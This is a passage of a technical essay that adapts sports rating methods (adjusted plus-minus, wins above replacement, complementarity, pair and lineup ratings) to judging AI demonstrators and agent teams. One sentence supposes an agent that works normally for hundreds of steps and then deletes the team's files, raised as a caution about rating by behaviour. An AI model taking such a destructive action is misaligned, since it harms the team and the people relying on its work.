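*Hybrid Machine Learning Forecasts for the UEFA EURO 2020* (2021) uses football ratings that pull each player's rating toward those of his most frequent teammates instead of toward the average player's. This makes sense when strong clubs sign strong players. When teams are drawn at random, teammates are no more similar in skill than any other demonstrators, so this prior would only add bias.

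### Pooling demonstrators

A third remedy pools the data of demonstrators with short records. The crudest version puts them all in a single group. Watts and colleagues did this with NBA players who averaged under ten minutes per appearance, replacing their individual columns with columns that count how many such players each side had on the court. Compared with deleting the players' columns, this lowered the average prediction error from 12.897 to 12.856 points and helped in 13 of 16 seasons. The gain over giving every player a column was only 0.026 points and could be chance. Grouping mainly helps in rating everyone else, since all members of the group get the same rating.

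EV-Clustering, which Franzmeyer and colleagues developed, looks for groups whose members contribute about equally. It works as follows:

1. Choose a number of clusters and assign every demonstrator to one.
2. Replace the names in each lineup with cluster labels, and average the scores of all lineups that now look the same.
3. Calculate an Exchange Value for each cluster and give it to every member.
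4. Measure the variance of these values across all demonstrators.
5. Change the assignments to increase that variance, and repeat until it stops growing.

To avoid settling for a poor solution, they start this search from 500 random assignments and keep the result with the highest variance.

Maximizing variance is easiest to justify when contributions are additive. Each cluster's Exchange Value is then the mean true value of its members, shifted and scaled by the same amounts for every cluster. The total variance of the demonstrators' true values is fixed, and it is the sum of the variance between clusters and the variance within them. Maximizing the variance between clusters therefore minimizes the variance within them, which groups demonstrators of similar value together.

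The four demonstrators A, B, C and D are worth 16, 10, 10 and 7, and these values have a variance of 10.7. Putting A in one cluster and the other three in another gives cluster means of 16 and 9 and a variance between clusters of 9.2. Pairing A with B and C with D gives means of 13 and 8.5 and a variance between clusters of 5.1. With three clusters, the best choice is to put B and C together, which keeps the full variance of 10.7 between clusters because B and C have the same value.

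This argument holds only if contributions are additive. A demonstrator who is excellent with one partner and useless with another has no single value to cluster on. Luck is a problem even when contributions are additive, because grouping lucky demonstrators together and unlucky ones together also makes the clusters differ more. The search is more likely to choose such groupings when there are fewer scores.

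Franzmeyer and colleagues' test is consistent with this. They simulated Overcooked cooks, each with a hidden setting that ranged from sabotage to near-perfect play. When the data covered half of the possible pairs, EV-Clustering cut the within-cluster variance of this setting by about 89%. The clusters got worse as the data covered fewer pairs, and were worst when each cook appeared only once.

Giving a whole cluster one rating also wastes the records of members who appear often. If the cluster's mean is used as the prior centre instead, each member's own scores can gradually outweigh it. The penalty should then be stronger, because skill varies less within a good cluster than across all demonstrators. If the clusters explain three quarters of the variance in skill, τ² falls to a quarter of its former value and λ = σ²/τ² rises from 20 to 80. Terner and Franks describe a similar model for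 basketball shooting, which pulls estimates for players with few attempts toward those for players of similar style. It improved predictions of whether shots would go in, especially for players with few attempts.

### When every demonstrator appears once

When participants get a new identifier in every trajectory, only their behaviour can distinguish teammates. For Overcooked, Franzmeyer and colleagues turn behaviour into clusters in this way:

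1. Find the 200 situations that occur most often in the recordings.
2. For each cook, work out how often they took each available action in each situation.
3. Compress this long list of frequencies into three numbers with principal component analysis, a standard method that keeps as much of the variation as possible.
4. Group cooks with similar numbers into three clusters.
5. Run EV-Clustering from this starting point, with a small penalty for moving away from it.

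Only the last of the five steps uses the scores. Without clustering, the average error in the estimated Exchange Values grew as the data covered fewer of the possible groups. The error was largest for fully anonymized data, where clustering by behaviour produced the large reduction mentioned earlier.

The simulation favoured clustering by behaviour because the simulated cooks differed in a single setting that controlled both how they behaved and how much they helped. Cooks who behaved similarly were therefore bound to contribute similarly. Franzmeyer and colleagues caution that behaviour may not produce such good clusters on real data. They could not check this on their recordings of human cooks, because nobody knows those cooks' true contributions.

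Similar behaviour is poor evidence for a rating when a rare action decides the result. Two agents may work identically for hundreds of steps before one deletes the team's files, and summaries of how they act in common situations would be nearly the same. For StarCraft, Franzmeyer and colleagues summarize each agent by its short sequences of actions and leave out sequences that fewer than 5% of agents used, which could remove the mistake that decided the result.

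Similar behavior is also poor evidence of similar skill when the record doesn't show how good each action was. Two reviewers who each approve nine programs out of ten look alike in the record, even if one rejects the only faulty program and the other rejects a good one.

Teammates also affect behaviour. A good cook whose partner blocks the counter will spend much of the game waiting, and may be clustered with cooks who wait because they don't know what to do. With only one trajectory per cook, the data don't show how that cook behaves with other partners. Fixed roles cause a similar problem, because planners behave alike whether or not they plan well. Clustering within each role at least keeps the clusters from just matching the roles.

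## Setting the replacement baseline

Most of the ratings so far set zero at the average. Moving zero changes every rating by the same amount, so it doesn't affect comparisons between demonstrators. It does matter when a developer asks whether a demonstrator is worth keeping, or how much they added over all their trajectories, because the answers depend on who would otherwise have done the work. Baseball analysts usually assume a substitute at replacement level, the quality of a player the team could hire cheaply. According to Evolving-Hockey's *Wins Above Replacement* (2019), the baseball writer Bill James proposed this baseline in the early 1980s.

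### Why average is too high

Baumer, Jensen and Matthews (2013), in *openWAR*, point out that when a baseball player is injured, his team will probably have to replace him with someone from the minor leagues who is considerably worse than average. An average regular is therefore valuable to his team, even though his rating relative to average is zero.

Measuring from average can also make a reserve look better than a regular. FanGraphs' *Why Replacement Level?* compares two hitters from 2012. Zack Cozart batted 600 times and produced 8.1 runs fewer than an average hitter would have. Danny Worth batted 90 times and produced 2.9 fewer. Worth's total is better only because he played so little. If he had batted 600 times at the same rate, he would have been about 19 runs below average.

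Wins above replacement (WAR) avoids this by comparing each player with a replacement-level player given the same playing time:

total above replacement = playing time × (rating − replacement level)

The baseline determines how much playing time counts. Paine (2009), in *So, Who's This "Replacement Player" I Keep Hearing About, Anyway?*, explains that a lower baseline favours players who play a lot, and a higher one favours those who do well per minute. If the baseline were set at Kobe Bryant's level, nearly everyone in basketball would have a negative total. FanGraphs still considers an average baseline useful for judging how well a part-time player used his chances, especially when arguing that he should get more of them.

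### Where baseball draws the line

The baseball statistics sites FanGraphs and Baseball-Reference used different replacement levels until 2013, when they agreed on a winning percentage of .294, as FanGraphs' *Unifying Replacement Level* reports. A team of replacement-level players would win about 48 of its 162 games. An average team wins half its games, so the 30 teams together total 30 × 162 × (0.500 − 0.294) ≈ 1,000 wins above replacement (WAR) each season, which both sites divide among the players.

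FanGraphs had previously used .265 and Baseball-Reference .320. The change alone lowered FanGraphs' career WAR for Luis Aparicio, who played for a very long time, by 14.2 from 63.5.

There is some evidence that .294 is about right. FanGraphs looked at 24 players whom teams had recently signed to minor-league contracts or picked up after other teams gave them up. Their combined WAR over the previous two seasons was almost exactly zero by the old FanGraphs baseline, so it would be slightly below zero by the new one. Of the 628 players with at least 6,000 career turns at bat, all but one are above the new baseline. This suggests that the baseline is not too high, but it could still be too low.

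SABR's *Baseball Player Won-Lost Records* favors average as the baseline, on the grounds that analysts can measure wins above average, whereas replacement level is more of a theoretical concept. That is a fair objection to treating .294 as an empirical finding. But average is also a chosen baseline, and it is the wrong one for estimating what a team would lose without a player.

### openWAR

Baumer and colleagues consider the 1,000-WAR convention arbitrary and derive replacement level from the size of team rosters. Thirty teams of 25 active players make 750 roster places. They give 390 places to the position players (everyone except pitchers) who batted most often, and 360 to the pitchers who faced the most batters. Everyone else counts as a replacement, which in 2012 meant 534 of 1,284 players.

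Each player is then compared with a "shadow", who performs like the average replacement in the same number of plays. About ten runs are worth one win, so

WAR = (player's runs above average − shadow's runs above average) / 10

The 2012 total was 1,166 WAR. Counting more players as replacements raises the shadows' performance and lowers the total, so one can bring it down to 1,000 to match the two sites.

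Unlike earlier versions of WAR, openWAR also reports uncertainty. Baumer and colleagues simulated 3,500 seasons by drawing plays at random from the real season, with repeats allowed, and recalculated everyone's WAR each time. They applied this to the well-known dispute over whether Mike Trout or Miguel Cabrera deserved the 2012 American League Most Valuable Player award. The two sites had Trout ahead by more than three wins, while openWAR had him ahead by about one. His 95% interval was 5.8 to 11.3 WAR and Cabrera's was 4.3 to 10.5, and Cabrera came out ahead in nearly 32% of the simulated seasons. These intervals account for luck in individual plays, but not for disagreement about where to set replacement level.

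### What carries over to team scores

Baseball WAR mostly adds up individual events. For each turn at bat, openWAR calculates how much the play changed the number of runs the batting team could expect to score, and adds any runs that scored. It divides this value between the batter and the runners, and subtracts the same total from the pitcher and fielders, split partly according to where the ball landed. This method needs a record of what each player did and what it was worth, which a single score for a program written by four agents doesn't provide.

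The baseline is easier to transfer because it requires only a rating and playing time. Evolving-Hockey combines it with ratings largely from regularized plus-minus regressions. For power plays, for example, its analysts pooled 816 forwards with little power-play time over 11 seasons. Together they were 251.7 goals below average in 39,064 minutes, or 0.387 goals per 60 minutes. Taylor Hall was 6.4 goals above average in 220 power-play minutes in 2017–18. A replacement would have been 1.4 goals below average in that time, so Hall was worth 7.8 goals above replacement.

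### Two demonstrators, two baselines

The same step can reverse a ranking of demonstrators. In an invented example, P has a rating of +0.5 over 400 trajectories, Q has a rating of +4 over 60, and replacement level is −2. Sports Reference (2014) uses the same replacement level for Box Plus/Minus, a basketball rating in points per 100 possessions.

| | P | Q |
|---|---|---|
| Rating | +0.5 | +4 |
| Trajectories | 400 | 60 |
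| Total above average | 400 × 0.5 = 200 | 60 × 4 = 240 |
| Total above replacement | 400 × 2.5 = 1,000 | 60 × 6 = 360 |

Q leads by 40 points if the baseline is average, but P leads by 640 if it is replacement level. They tie at a baseline of about −0.12, and P leads at any baseline further below average.

These totals measure what each demonstrator contributed to the recorded work, and P's total is higher. For deciding whom to record next or whose behaviour to copy, the relevant measure is the rating, and Q's is higher. Over another 100 trajectories, Q would be expected to add 350 points more than P, whatever the baseline.

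The totals are also uncertain. If luck in a single score has a standard deviation of 10 and everyone else's rating is known, the standard error is 200 for P's total, 77 for Q's, and 214 for the difference between them. Q's lead of 40 above average is therefore negligible, while P's lead of 640 above replacement is three standard errors. But this assumes that replacement level is exactly −2. If that estimate came from only 50 trajectories, its standard error would be 1.4. Every point of error would change P's lead by 340, so the standard error of the lead would rise to about 530. Estimating replacement level therefore requires plenty of data when demonstrators have very different numbers of trajectories.

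### Pooling little-used players in a regression

The reference group in Rosenbaum's regression was a kind of replacement baseline. It consisted of all players with under 250 minutes over two seasons, which left 420 players with individual ratings. A rater who wants ratings above replacement can skip Rosenbaum's last step, which shifts the ratings so that the average player is at zero.

A cut-off can also reduce the number of ratings the regression has to estimate. Sill chose his by cross-validation. With least squares and one season of data, pooling everyone with under 1,200 minutes gave the best predictions. That is nearly 15 minutes a game over a full season, so the pool would include many players who appear regularly and whom a team could not replace cheaply. A cut-off that gives good predictions is therefore not necessarily a good definition of replacement level. With ridge regression,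 the cut-off made little difference because the penalty already steadied the ratings of players with few minutes.

A pool of players chosen to represent replacement level can still set the baseline too high. *NHL WAR (Wins Above Replacement) Explained* describes a hockey model that defines replacement level by playing time. Its replacement skaters were slightly above average in defence, and 37% of the skaters with at least 200 minutes over three seasons rated below replacement level. Either teams gave ice time to many players they could easily have replaced with better ones, or the pooled players were better than the ones teams could readily get.

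Defining replacement level separately for each role also helps. *nflWAR* (2018), a version of WAR for American football, does this by relabelling little-used players before fitting its regressions, so a little-used quarterback becomes "Replacement QB". A running back who often catches passes but seldom carries the ball can count as a replacement only as a ball carrier. For a team of agents, this would mean one baseline for planners and another for reviewers, and an agent with a long record as a planner could still be a newcomer as a reviewer.

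### Dummy RAPM

Some analysts delete the columns of little-used players instead of pooling them. The stretches with those players stay in the data, so the regression treats a lineup with one deleted player as if it had only four members. If the deleted player was poor, his teammates' ratings come out too low.

Suppose a demonstrator spends half of their trajectories with a deleted teammate who is worth −2 points. If everyone else's rating is known, the demonstrator's own rating comes out one point too low. Two equally skilled demonstrators could then get different ratings just because one worked more often with deleted teammates.

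Watts and colleagues fix this with count columns. Their method, Dummy RAPM, has ten of them. Five show whether the home lineup has exactly one, two, three, four or five excluded players, and the other five do the same for the away lineup. Ridge regression then estimates the effect of each count, with its own penalty strength.

Their data cover 19,589 games from 16 seasons. To choose the ten-minute cut-off, they fitted ratings to October–December games with several cut-offs and compared the resulting predictions for January and February games. The final test on March and April games gave these errors.

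| Treatment of players under ten minutes per appearance | Average prediction error (points) |
|---|---|
| A column for each player | 12.882 |
| Columns deleted, no counts | 12.897 |
| Columns deleted, counts added | 12.856 |

Deleting the columns without adding the counts gave a slightly higher error than keeping a column for everyone. The improvement from adding the counts is probably real but very small, with a 95% interval of 0.013 to 0.070 points. Excluded players took part in few stretches, which limits how much any treatment of them can change the predictions.

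Compared with a player rated zero, one excluded player in the home lineup lowered the home side's margin by an average of 1.59 points per 100 possessions, and one in the away lineup raised it by 0.82. These figures give a rough idea of how far little-used players are below the rest, but Watts and colleagues warn against reading them as ratings of individuals. Coaches may bring on such players when a game is already decided or when others are injured, which can also affect the margin. The estimate for two excluded home players was only −0.59, though two should lower the margin more than one. Lineups with two were about an eighth as common as those with one, so the ridge penalty pulled their estimate much closer to zero.

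The method is easy to apply to demonstrators. With teams of four, the regression needs at most four extra columns, one for each possible number of rarely seen members on a team. If a developer stopped using those members because their work was poor, the coefficients on these columns are a fair guide to how a weak substitute would perform. They are not a fair guide if the members merely joined late.

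### Who would take a demonstrator's place

A baseball club can usually replace a player with someone from the minor leagues. A developer who drops a demonstrator might hire another, use the current model, collect more data from the demonstrators already kept, or leave the place empty. Whether the demonstrator is worth keeping can depend on which replacement the developer would use. Suppose the next demonstrator available for hire would rate −2, the current model rates +1, and the demonstrators already kept average +3. P, rated +0.5, is 2.5 points better than the new hire, half a point worse than the current model, and 2.5 points worse than more data from the others.

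The next available demonstrator is the right baseline while a developer is still recruiting and would fill an open place with a newcomer. Trials are the best way to measure this baseline. Evolving-Hockey's analysts once based replacement level on players earning the minimum salary, but stopped because too few of those players had played enough. A developer can avoid this problem by placing ten newcomers in ten random lineups each. If luck adds variation to team scores with a standard deviation of 10 points, the newcomers' pooled average has a standard error of about one point, while each newcomer's own rating has a standard error of more than three points.

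The newcomer may also be an automated system. *DATAFARM* (2026) collected robot demonstrations automatically, with people needed only to set up and reset the scene. Policies trained on these demonstrations succeeded 56.7% of the time, compared with 61.7% for policies trained on human demonstrations. If a human demonstrator costs much more, that fairly small improvement would have to justify the price. A substitute's success at the task is a poor guide to the value of its demonstrations. Demonstrations from an ordinary robot planner completed their tasks, yet policies trained on them got only 43.3% of the way through a task on average, compared with 84.7% for policies trained on DATAFARM's demonstrations.

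If the model in training can already do the work, the developer should compare demonstrators with that model, since copying a worse demonstrator could make it worse. *Blending Imitation and Reinforcement Learning for Robust Policy Improvement* (2023) does this by adding the learner's own policy to the set of experts it may follow. Otherwise, a learner that always follows the best expert in a given situation would copy that expert even when the learner itself was better. A developer can put the current model on the same scale as the demonstrators by including it in some of the random lineups and giving it a column in the regression. The developer then has to update the baseline during training, and a demonstrator who was worth copying at the start may not be later.

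When the demonstrators already kept are still available and the amount of data is fixed, the right baseline is more data from them. This baseline is usually above average. In the example, dropping D (worth 7) and recording more of A, B and C (who average 12) raises the mean value by 1.25 points. But B and C are each worth 10, which is below that average, so by the same reasoning they should be dropped next, leaving only A.

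In sport, limited playing time prevents this. Paine notes that when Dwyane Wade is injured, his minutes go to a good reserve, whose own minutes go to a weaker one, and so on down the bench. An AI demonstrator can fill many places at once, so the data is more likely to be the limit. If A always works the same way, more recordings of A may add little, and they can't show how to handle situations A never meets. *Is Diversity All You Need for Scalable Robotic Manipulation?* (2025) found that a variety of tasks matters more than many demonstrations of each one, while a variety of demonstrators can hinder learning because they work at different speeds. This suggests that, at least for robots, fewer demonstrators may be acceptable if their extra recordings cover new tasks.

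An empty place is the right baseline when the team could work without the member and nobody would replace them. Extra members can even lower a team's score. *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) found that accuracy on abstract algebra and formal logic fell by 27.45% when teams running on the model Llama-3.1-70B grew from one agent to eight. On those tasks, a ninth agent as good as the other eight could still rate below an empty place. If every recorded team has the same size, the regression cannot estimate where an empty place falls on the rating scale, so the developer also needs scores from smaller teams.

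Removing an agent measures the value of having anyone in its role, so it can give very different results from substituting another model. *Agents that Matter* compared the two methods on a Minecraft planning task, replacing GPT-5.4 with the weaker GPT-OSS-120B one agent at a time. It measured how evenly importance was spread across the team, with 1 meaning perfectly evenly. Teams led by an orchestrator scored 0.58 when agents were removed and 0.93 when their model was replaced. Removal concentrated importance in roles the team could hardly do without, such as the orchestrator. In teams where all agents shared their findings directly, importance was spread more evenly under removal (0.71) than under replacement (0.47). A developer who plans to swap in another model should therefore use that model as the baseline, even if removing agents is easier to test.

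## When contributions do not add up: complementarity, roles and selected lineups

The regression assumes that a team's score is the sum of what its members are worth, plus luck unrelated to who was on the team. This assumption fails if a member's contribution depends on the teammates, or if whoever chose the lineups responded to something that also affects the score. The sum can also mislead when only one member ever did a certain job. Neither ridge regression nor more data of the same kind corrects these problems.

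### Complementarity

In this invented example, two reviewers work with two implementers, and the table gives each pair's average score.

| | Careful implementer | Careless implementer |
|---|---|---|
| Thorough reviewer | 30 | 26 |
| Hasty reviewer | 28 | 12 |

The thorough reviewer is 2 points better than the hasty one alongside the careful implementer, but 14 points better alongside the careless one, who leaves far more errors to catch. No single number per person fits all four scores. The regression still reports one gap between the reviewers, which is a weighted average of 2 and 14. The weight for each implementer is

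n₁n₂/(n₁ + n₂)

where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of trajectories that the two reviewers had with that implementer. The answer therefore depends on who worked with whom, even without any luck in the scores.

| Trajectories with the careful implementer (thorough, hasty) | Trajectories with the careless implementer (thorough, hasty) | Estimated gap between reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| 10, 10 | 10, 10 | 8 |
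| 18, 18 | 2, 2 | 3.2 |
| 2, 2 | 18, 18 | 12.8 |
| 20, 10 | 10, 0 | 2 |

In the last row, the hasty reviewer never works with the careless implementer, perhaps because everyone expected them to do badly together. The additive model then fits every recorded score perfectly, but it predicts 24 for the missing pair, which would actually score 12.

### Do NBA ratings rise with better teammates?

Ghimire, Ehrlich and Sanders (2020), in *Measuring individual worker output in a complementary team setting*, looked for this problem in ESPN's Real Plus-Minus, a regularized adjusted plus-minus rating. Their data cover 810 NBA players over the six seasons from 2013–14 to 2018–19. Their main model is

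rating = player effect + season effect + β × teammates' average rating + age terms + error

The player effect absorbs a player's usual level, so β measures whether the same player rates higher in seasons when his teammates are better. More than a third of players typically change teams within two seasons, which provides plenty of variation in teammates. The estimate of β is 0.17 (standard error 0.036), so raising the teammates' average by one standard deviation (1.44 points) adds about 0.25 points to a player's rating. The standard deviation of the ratings themselves is 2.57.

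A second model gives a much larger β of 0.66. It predicts the teammates' current ratings from their ratings a year earlier, so that a player's influence on his teammates this season can't produce the result. But this model has no player effects. If good players tend to join good teams, players with better teammates will have higher ratings even if nobody affects anybody else. *Social Interactions in Endogenous Groups* (2023) describes the same bias in education, where college admissions group similar students, so peers look more influential than they are. The estimate of 0.17 is therefore more credible.

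Even the 0.17 may not come from complementarity. Because ridge regression splits credit between players who usually appear together, a new star could raise his partners' ratings without changing how they play. A better coach could also raise the whole team's ratings. The study gives good evidence that the ratings depend partly on teammates, but not good evidence of why.

Ghimire and colleagues conclude that the ratings are unsuitable for prediction outside the data that produced them. That conclusion is too strong, because Sill's ridge ratings helped predict new games. With β at 0.17, a player who moves from teammates one standard deviation below average to teammates one standard deviation above would gain only about half a point. A developer can run a cleaner version of this study, because assigning teams at random rules out sorting and an unchanged AI system doesn't age.

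### When only one member did the job

Suppose a pool contains only one reviewer, who took part in half of the trajectories, and the other half had no reviewer. Teams averaged 20 points with the reviewer and 12 without, so the regression credits the reviewer with 8 points. Another reviewer might have raised the average to 25, but the data can't show this, because the column for the pool's only reviewer is identical to a column for having any reviewer.

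In causal inference, the condition that fails here is called positivity. *The Counterfactual Combine* (Susmann and D'Alessandro, 2026) explains it for individual tasks such as kicking field goals. To rank players by how each would have done on everyone's attempts, every player must have had some chance of facing every kind of attempt. A relief pitcher who only comes on late in close games fails this condition. Comparing each player with whoever usually takes the same kinds of attempts requires less overlap, but it does not give a ranking, because each player is measured on a different set of attempts.

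Zhou and Guan separate what a player is capable of, what the team asks him to do and how well he does it. If an agent has only ever reviewed, its reviewing record is weak evidence of how well it plans. The remedy is to have at least two demonstrators do each job on similar tasks and compare them within that job.

### Lineups chosen for a reason

Strong demonstrators can work mostly with other strong ones without biasing the regression, provided that contributions add up and the lineups overlap enough. In *Teams*, Bonhomme (2021) states that the method requires the choice of team, given the members' abilities, to be unrelated to the other things that affect the result. This requirement fails if people know something about a project's prospects before they join it.

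A plus-minus rating also fails when a developer sends the best agents to the hardest tasks. Suppose E and F compete for the same place on a team, and E adds 5 points more than F on both easy and hard tasks. Teams with F score 30 on easy tasks and 15 on hard ones. E gets 40 of the 50 hard tasks and only 10 of the 50 easy ones, and F gets the rest. E's trajectories then average 23 and F's average 27, so E looks 4 points worse. Ridge regression shrinks this gap but can't reverse it, and more trajectories make the estimate more precise without correcting it. Adding a column for difficulty gives the correct gap of 5, because the regression then compares E and F on tasks of the same difficulty.

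*Moving from Machine Learning to Statistics* (2024) reports a similar bias in American football, in models that estimate the points a team should expect from a given situation. Good teams run 32% of plays and bad teams 26%, and good teams score 0.7 more points per drive. Models that ignore team quality therefore overestimate what an average team would score. The paper proposes including a measure of team quality such as the point spread, which is bookmakers' expected margin before the game. For demonstrators, a comparable measure would be how often some standard agent succeeds at the task.

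A measure taken at the start is not enough if the lineup changes in response to how the work is going. An orchestrator may call in a debugging agent only after tests have failed, so that agent will appear mostly in low-scoring trajectories. The regression should control for the state of the work when the agent joined. It should not control for anything the agent could have affected afterwards, such as the number of tests still failing an hour later, because that would remove part of the agent's contribution.

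Such corrections depend on data about what the person choosing the lineup knew. In a simulation of NBA injuries, *The Load Management Paradox* (2026) reweighted the data to correct for which players were on court. Weights based on age and recent workload removed 17% of the bias, while weights based on age alone removed none. Coaches also know about health, practice and opponents' tactics, which Zhou and Guan note that researchers may be unable to observe.

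### Terms for pairs and larger groups

The most direct way to allow for complementarity is to add a column for each pair, with a 1 when both members are present. Its coefficient is how much better or worse the pair does than its members' separate ratings imply. The difficulty is that twenty demonstrators form 190 pairs. In the earlier design with 500 random teams of four and σ = 10, each pair shares only about 16 trajectories, so its coefficient has a standard error of at least 2.5 points. Even if no pair had any special effect, the pair with the highest coefficient would probably seem about seven points better than the sum of its members by chance.

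Josephs and Upton (2024), in *Hypergraph adjusted plus-minus*, fitted a ridge regression with pair columns to NBA data, but found the approach unworkable for larger groups. They propose two alternatives based on hypergraphs, which are networks where one link can join any number of players. One of these, hypergraph adjusted plus-minus, keeps one column per player. Besides the rows for full lineups, it has a row for every smaller group that played together, with that group's total plus-minus. A group's rating is the regression's prediction for its row.

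This method cannot detect complementarity, because its prediction for a pair is the sum of two player ratings. For the Philadelphia 76ers in 2021–22, Joel Embiid's 14.1 and James Harden's 8.9 add up to 23.0, and the pair is rated 22.9. The rating of the lowest-rated pair, Deandre Jordan and Paul Reed, likewise reflects only their individual ratings. It does not measure how well they fit together, although Josephs and Upton note that both are big men with overlapping skills.

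Their other method, line graph adjusted plus-minus, gives every group its own value and pulls the values of groups that share many members toward each other. A pair's value can therefore differ from the sum of its members' values. Embiid and Tyrese Maxey had the best raw plus-minus of any 76ers pair, at 268, but rank only tenth under this method. Embiid and Matisse Thybulle rank fifth with a raw figure of 82, and Josephs and Upton attribute that rank to the pair's defence. They tested both methods by how well the player rankings agreed with established individual metrics, which does not test the pair values. Neither method adjusts for opponents.

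### Spectral analysis

*Identifying group contributions in NBA lineups with spectral analysis* (Devlin and Uminsky, 2020) divides a team's results into non-overlapping parts for the overall average, individuals, pairs, trios and so on, so a pair gets no credit for its members' individual strength. In the paper's small example, five players form ten pairs with an average score of 36.6. Players 2 and 3 have the highest score, 93, but they are also the two best individuals, and an additive model already predicts 71 for them. The remaining 22 is their pair effect. Players 1 and 5 score only 58, but the model predicts 9.7 for them, so their pair effect is 48.3, the largest of the ten.

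Devlin and Uminsky applied this to the 2015–16 Golden State Warriors. Stephen Curry, Draymond Green and Klay Thompson form the three best pairs and the best trio. The fourth-best pair is Leandro Barbosa and Marreese Speights, two reserves with poor individual values. This fits their raw figures: the Warriors outscored opponents by 7.8 points per 100 possessions with both on the court, but were outscored by 8.7 when Speights played without Barbosa. If luck has a standard deviation of 1.5 points per possession, as Sill's figures imply, the difference of about 16 points has a standard error of nearly 8, which makes it only moderate evidence for a pair picked out of 105.

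The method needs a value for each of the 3,003 lineups that 15 players can form, and most of them hardly play. Devlin and Uminsky use each lineup's total plus-minus, which is zero if it never played. This can create false pair effects, because two good players whom the coach often uses together get a large total even if their contributions simply add up. Devlin and Uminsky divide the results by the logarithm of the possessions played, but this doesn't fully remove the false effects.

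They also shuffled the scores randomly among lineups to see what results the method gives when there are no real group effects. Pairs then account for 3% of the total squared variation and trios for about 12%. With the Warriors' real scores, the figures are 9% and 20%, but with Portland's they are 2.7% and 11%, no more than chance would give. A ridge regression with terms for groups ranked the trio of Curry, Green and Thompson third, while the spectral method ranked it first. Small differences between groups are therefore not worth acting on.

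### L-RAPM

*Lineup Regularized Adjusted Plus-Minus (L-RAPM)* rates whole lineups and uses the players' ratings as a prior. Each five-player lineup has one column for offence and one for defence. The ridge penalty pulls each lineup's rating toward the league average plus the sum of its players' ratings from the previous season. Most lineups' ratings stay close to that sum because the average lineup plays only about 17 possessions on offence and 17 on defence in a season.

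The test used the 2023–24 NBA season and predicted each week's possessions from the weeks before. L-RAPM did better than raw lineup ratings overall, especially for lineups with little playing time. For lineups with more than 500 possessions, the two did about equally well. For lineups that had never played, L-RAPM's error was about 5% lower than the error from always predicting the league average.

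That last result is evidence for adding up individual ratings, because L-RAPM uses only those ratings to predict how a new lineup will do. The test didn't compare L-RAPM with summed player ratings for lineups that had already played, so it doesn't show whether letting a lineup's rating differ from the sum improves predictions.

### Bonhomme's types

Bonhomme reduces the number of unknowns by assuming that people fall into a few types. A team's expected result depends on its members' types, and the model estimates each person's probable type and the expected result for each combination of types. Four types give only ten kinds of pair, whereas the 1,871 inventors in his data could form about 1.7 million pairs. EV-Clustering also groups people, but it gives each group a single value instead of estimating one for each combination.

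The data are 12,793 US computing and communications patents granted from 1995 to 1999, each with one or two inventors. The measure of a patent's quality is how often later patents cite it, adjusted for the year. For the two most productive types, the estimated averages for two-inventor patents are as follows.

| | With a third-type inventor | With a top-type inventor |
|---|---|---|
| Third-type inventor | 27 | 53 |
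| Top-type inventor | 53 | 113 |

Replacing a third-type partner with a top-type one adds 26 citations when the other inventor is third-type and 60 when the other inventor is top-type. But such departures from additivity explain only 5% to 8% of the variance in two-inventor patents, compared with about 30% for differences between individuals. In similar data on economists' articles, they explain about 2%. An additive model would therefore capture most of the predictable variation but could be badly wrong about the best pairs.

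The data on economists also show how solo tests can mislead. When writing alone, the lowest type did slightly worse than the next type, with average journal-quality scores of 0.59 and 0.80. But with a top-type co-author, the lowest type averaged 11.3 and the next type 4.1. This finding is shaky, because in another version of the model, the lowest and top types wrote almost no articles together.

The method needs a lot of data per person, and Bonhomme kept only people with at least five patents or articles. He limited the model to teams of one or two because the computation is much harder for larger ones. The model also ignores roles. The results depend on assumptions about how teams form. When the model included who works with whom, the non-additive share for inventors fell below 1%.

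### Finding the problem in demonstrator data

For two reviewers and two implementers, additivity means that the two diagonals of the table have equal sums. In the example, the sums are 30 + 12 = 42 and 26 + 28 = 54, a difference of 12. With ten trajectories per pair and σ = 10, this difference has a standard error of 6.3, so even complementarity this strong would be hard to distinguish from luck. Forty trajectories per pair would halve the standard error.

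In a larger pool, an analyst can fit the additive regression and then average the residuals (actual minus predicted scores) over the trajectories each pair produced together. Shuffling the residuals among trajectories many times shows roughly how much these averages would vary by chance. If the real averages vary no more than that, the analyst has little reason to add pair terms. This check cannot assess pairs that never worked together.

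Another check is to rate the demonstrators twice, once from trajectories with strong partners and once from those with weak partners. It is better to split the trajectories by the partners' solo test results than by team scores, which would sort them partly by luck. In the example, the thorough reviewer's lead would be 2 points in one half and 14 in the other. A shift much larger than its standard error suggests complementarity, if the tasks in the two halves were equally hard.

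To check for selection, the analyst can fit the ratings with and without columns for task difficulty. If the ratings change a lot, some demonstrators got harder tasks than others, and the ratings without those columns are unreliable. If they barely change, the recorded kinds of difficulty are not a problem, but unrecorded ones may be. The analyst can also compare how often each demonstrator worked on tasks that a standard agent usually fails, which doesn't require team scores.

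### When to rate pairs or whole teams

Rating a pair makes sense if the developer plans to copy both members and use the copies together. The developer then doesn't need to divide credit between them, and their joint score already includes any complementarity. The same applies to a whole team with fixed members. If the copies will work with other partners, a pair's rating is a poor guide, because it may depend on those two members working together.

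Rating pairs also requires enough joint trajectories. With the 500 random teams, the pair effects would need strong shrinkage. If true pair effects have a standard deviation of 1 point, their penalty strength is λ = 10²/1² = 100, and 16 joint trajectories give a pair's own results a weight of only 16/(16 + 100), or 14%. The prediction would then be close to the sum of the individual ratings. A pair with 400 joint trajectories would have a weight of 80%, enough to justify its own rating. Rating whole teams would take even more data, because 20 demonstrators can form 4,845 teams of four, and few teams would appear more than once in 500 random draws.

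## Testing the ratings and reporting ranks

Every rating of a demonstrator, pair or team is an estimate with some error. An error that seems tolerable in a rating can still move a demonstrator many places in a ranking.

### From a standard error to a rank

In Ilardi's ratings for 2006–07, Rajon Rondo had 5.59 points with a standard error of 3.12 and ranked 16th among players who averaged at least 20 minutes a game. His rating was 5.59/3.12 = 1.79 standard errors above the average of zero, so the probability that he was better than average was about 96%. But Ilardi put the chance that Rondo did not belong in the top 20 at about 40%, which implies a top-20 cut-off of about 4.8, only a quarter of a standard error below his rating. Ilardi used data from the previous season and the playoffs to stabilize other players' ratings, but Rondo had no such data because he was new to the league and his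 team missed the playoffs.

Even the 96% is probably too high, because the calculation doesn't account for how rare very good players are. If true ratings have a standard deviation of 3 points around the average, the formula for demonstrators with few trajectories lowers Rondo's rating to 2.7, and the probability that he was above average falls to 89%.

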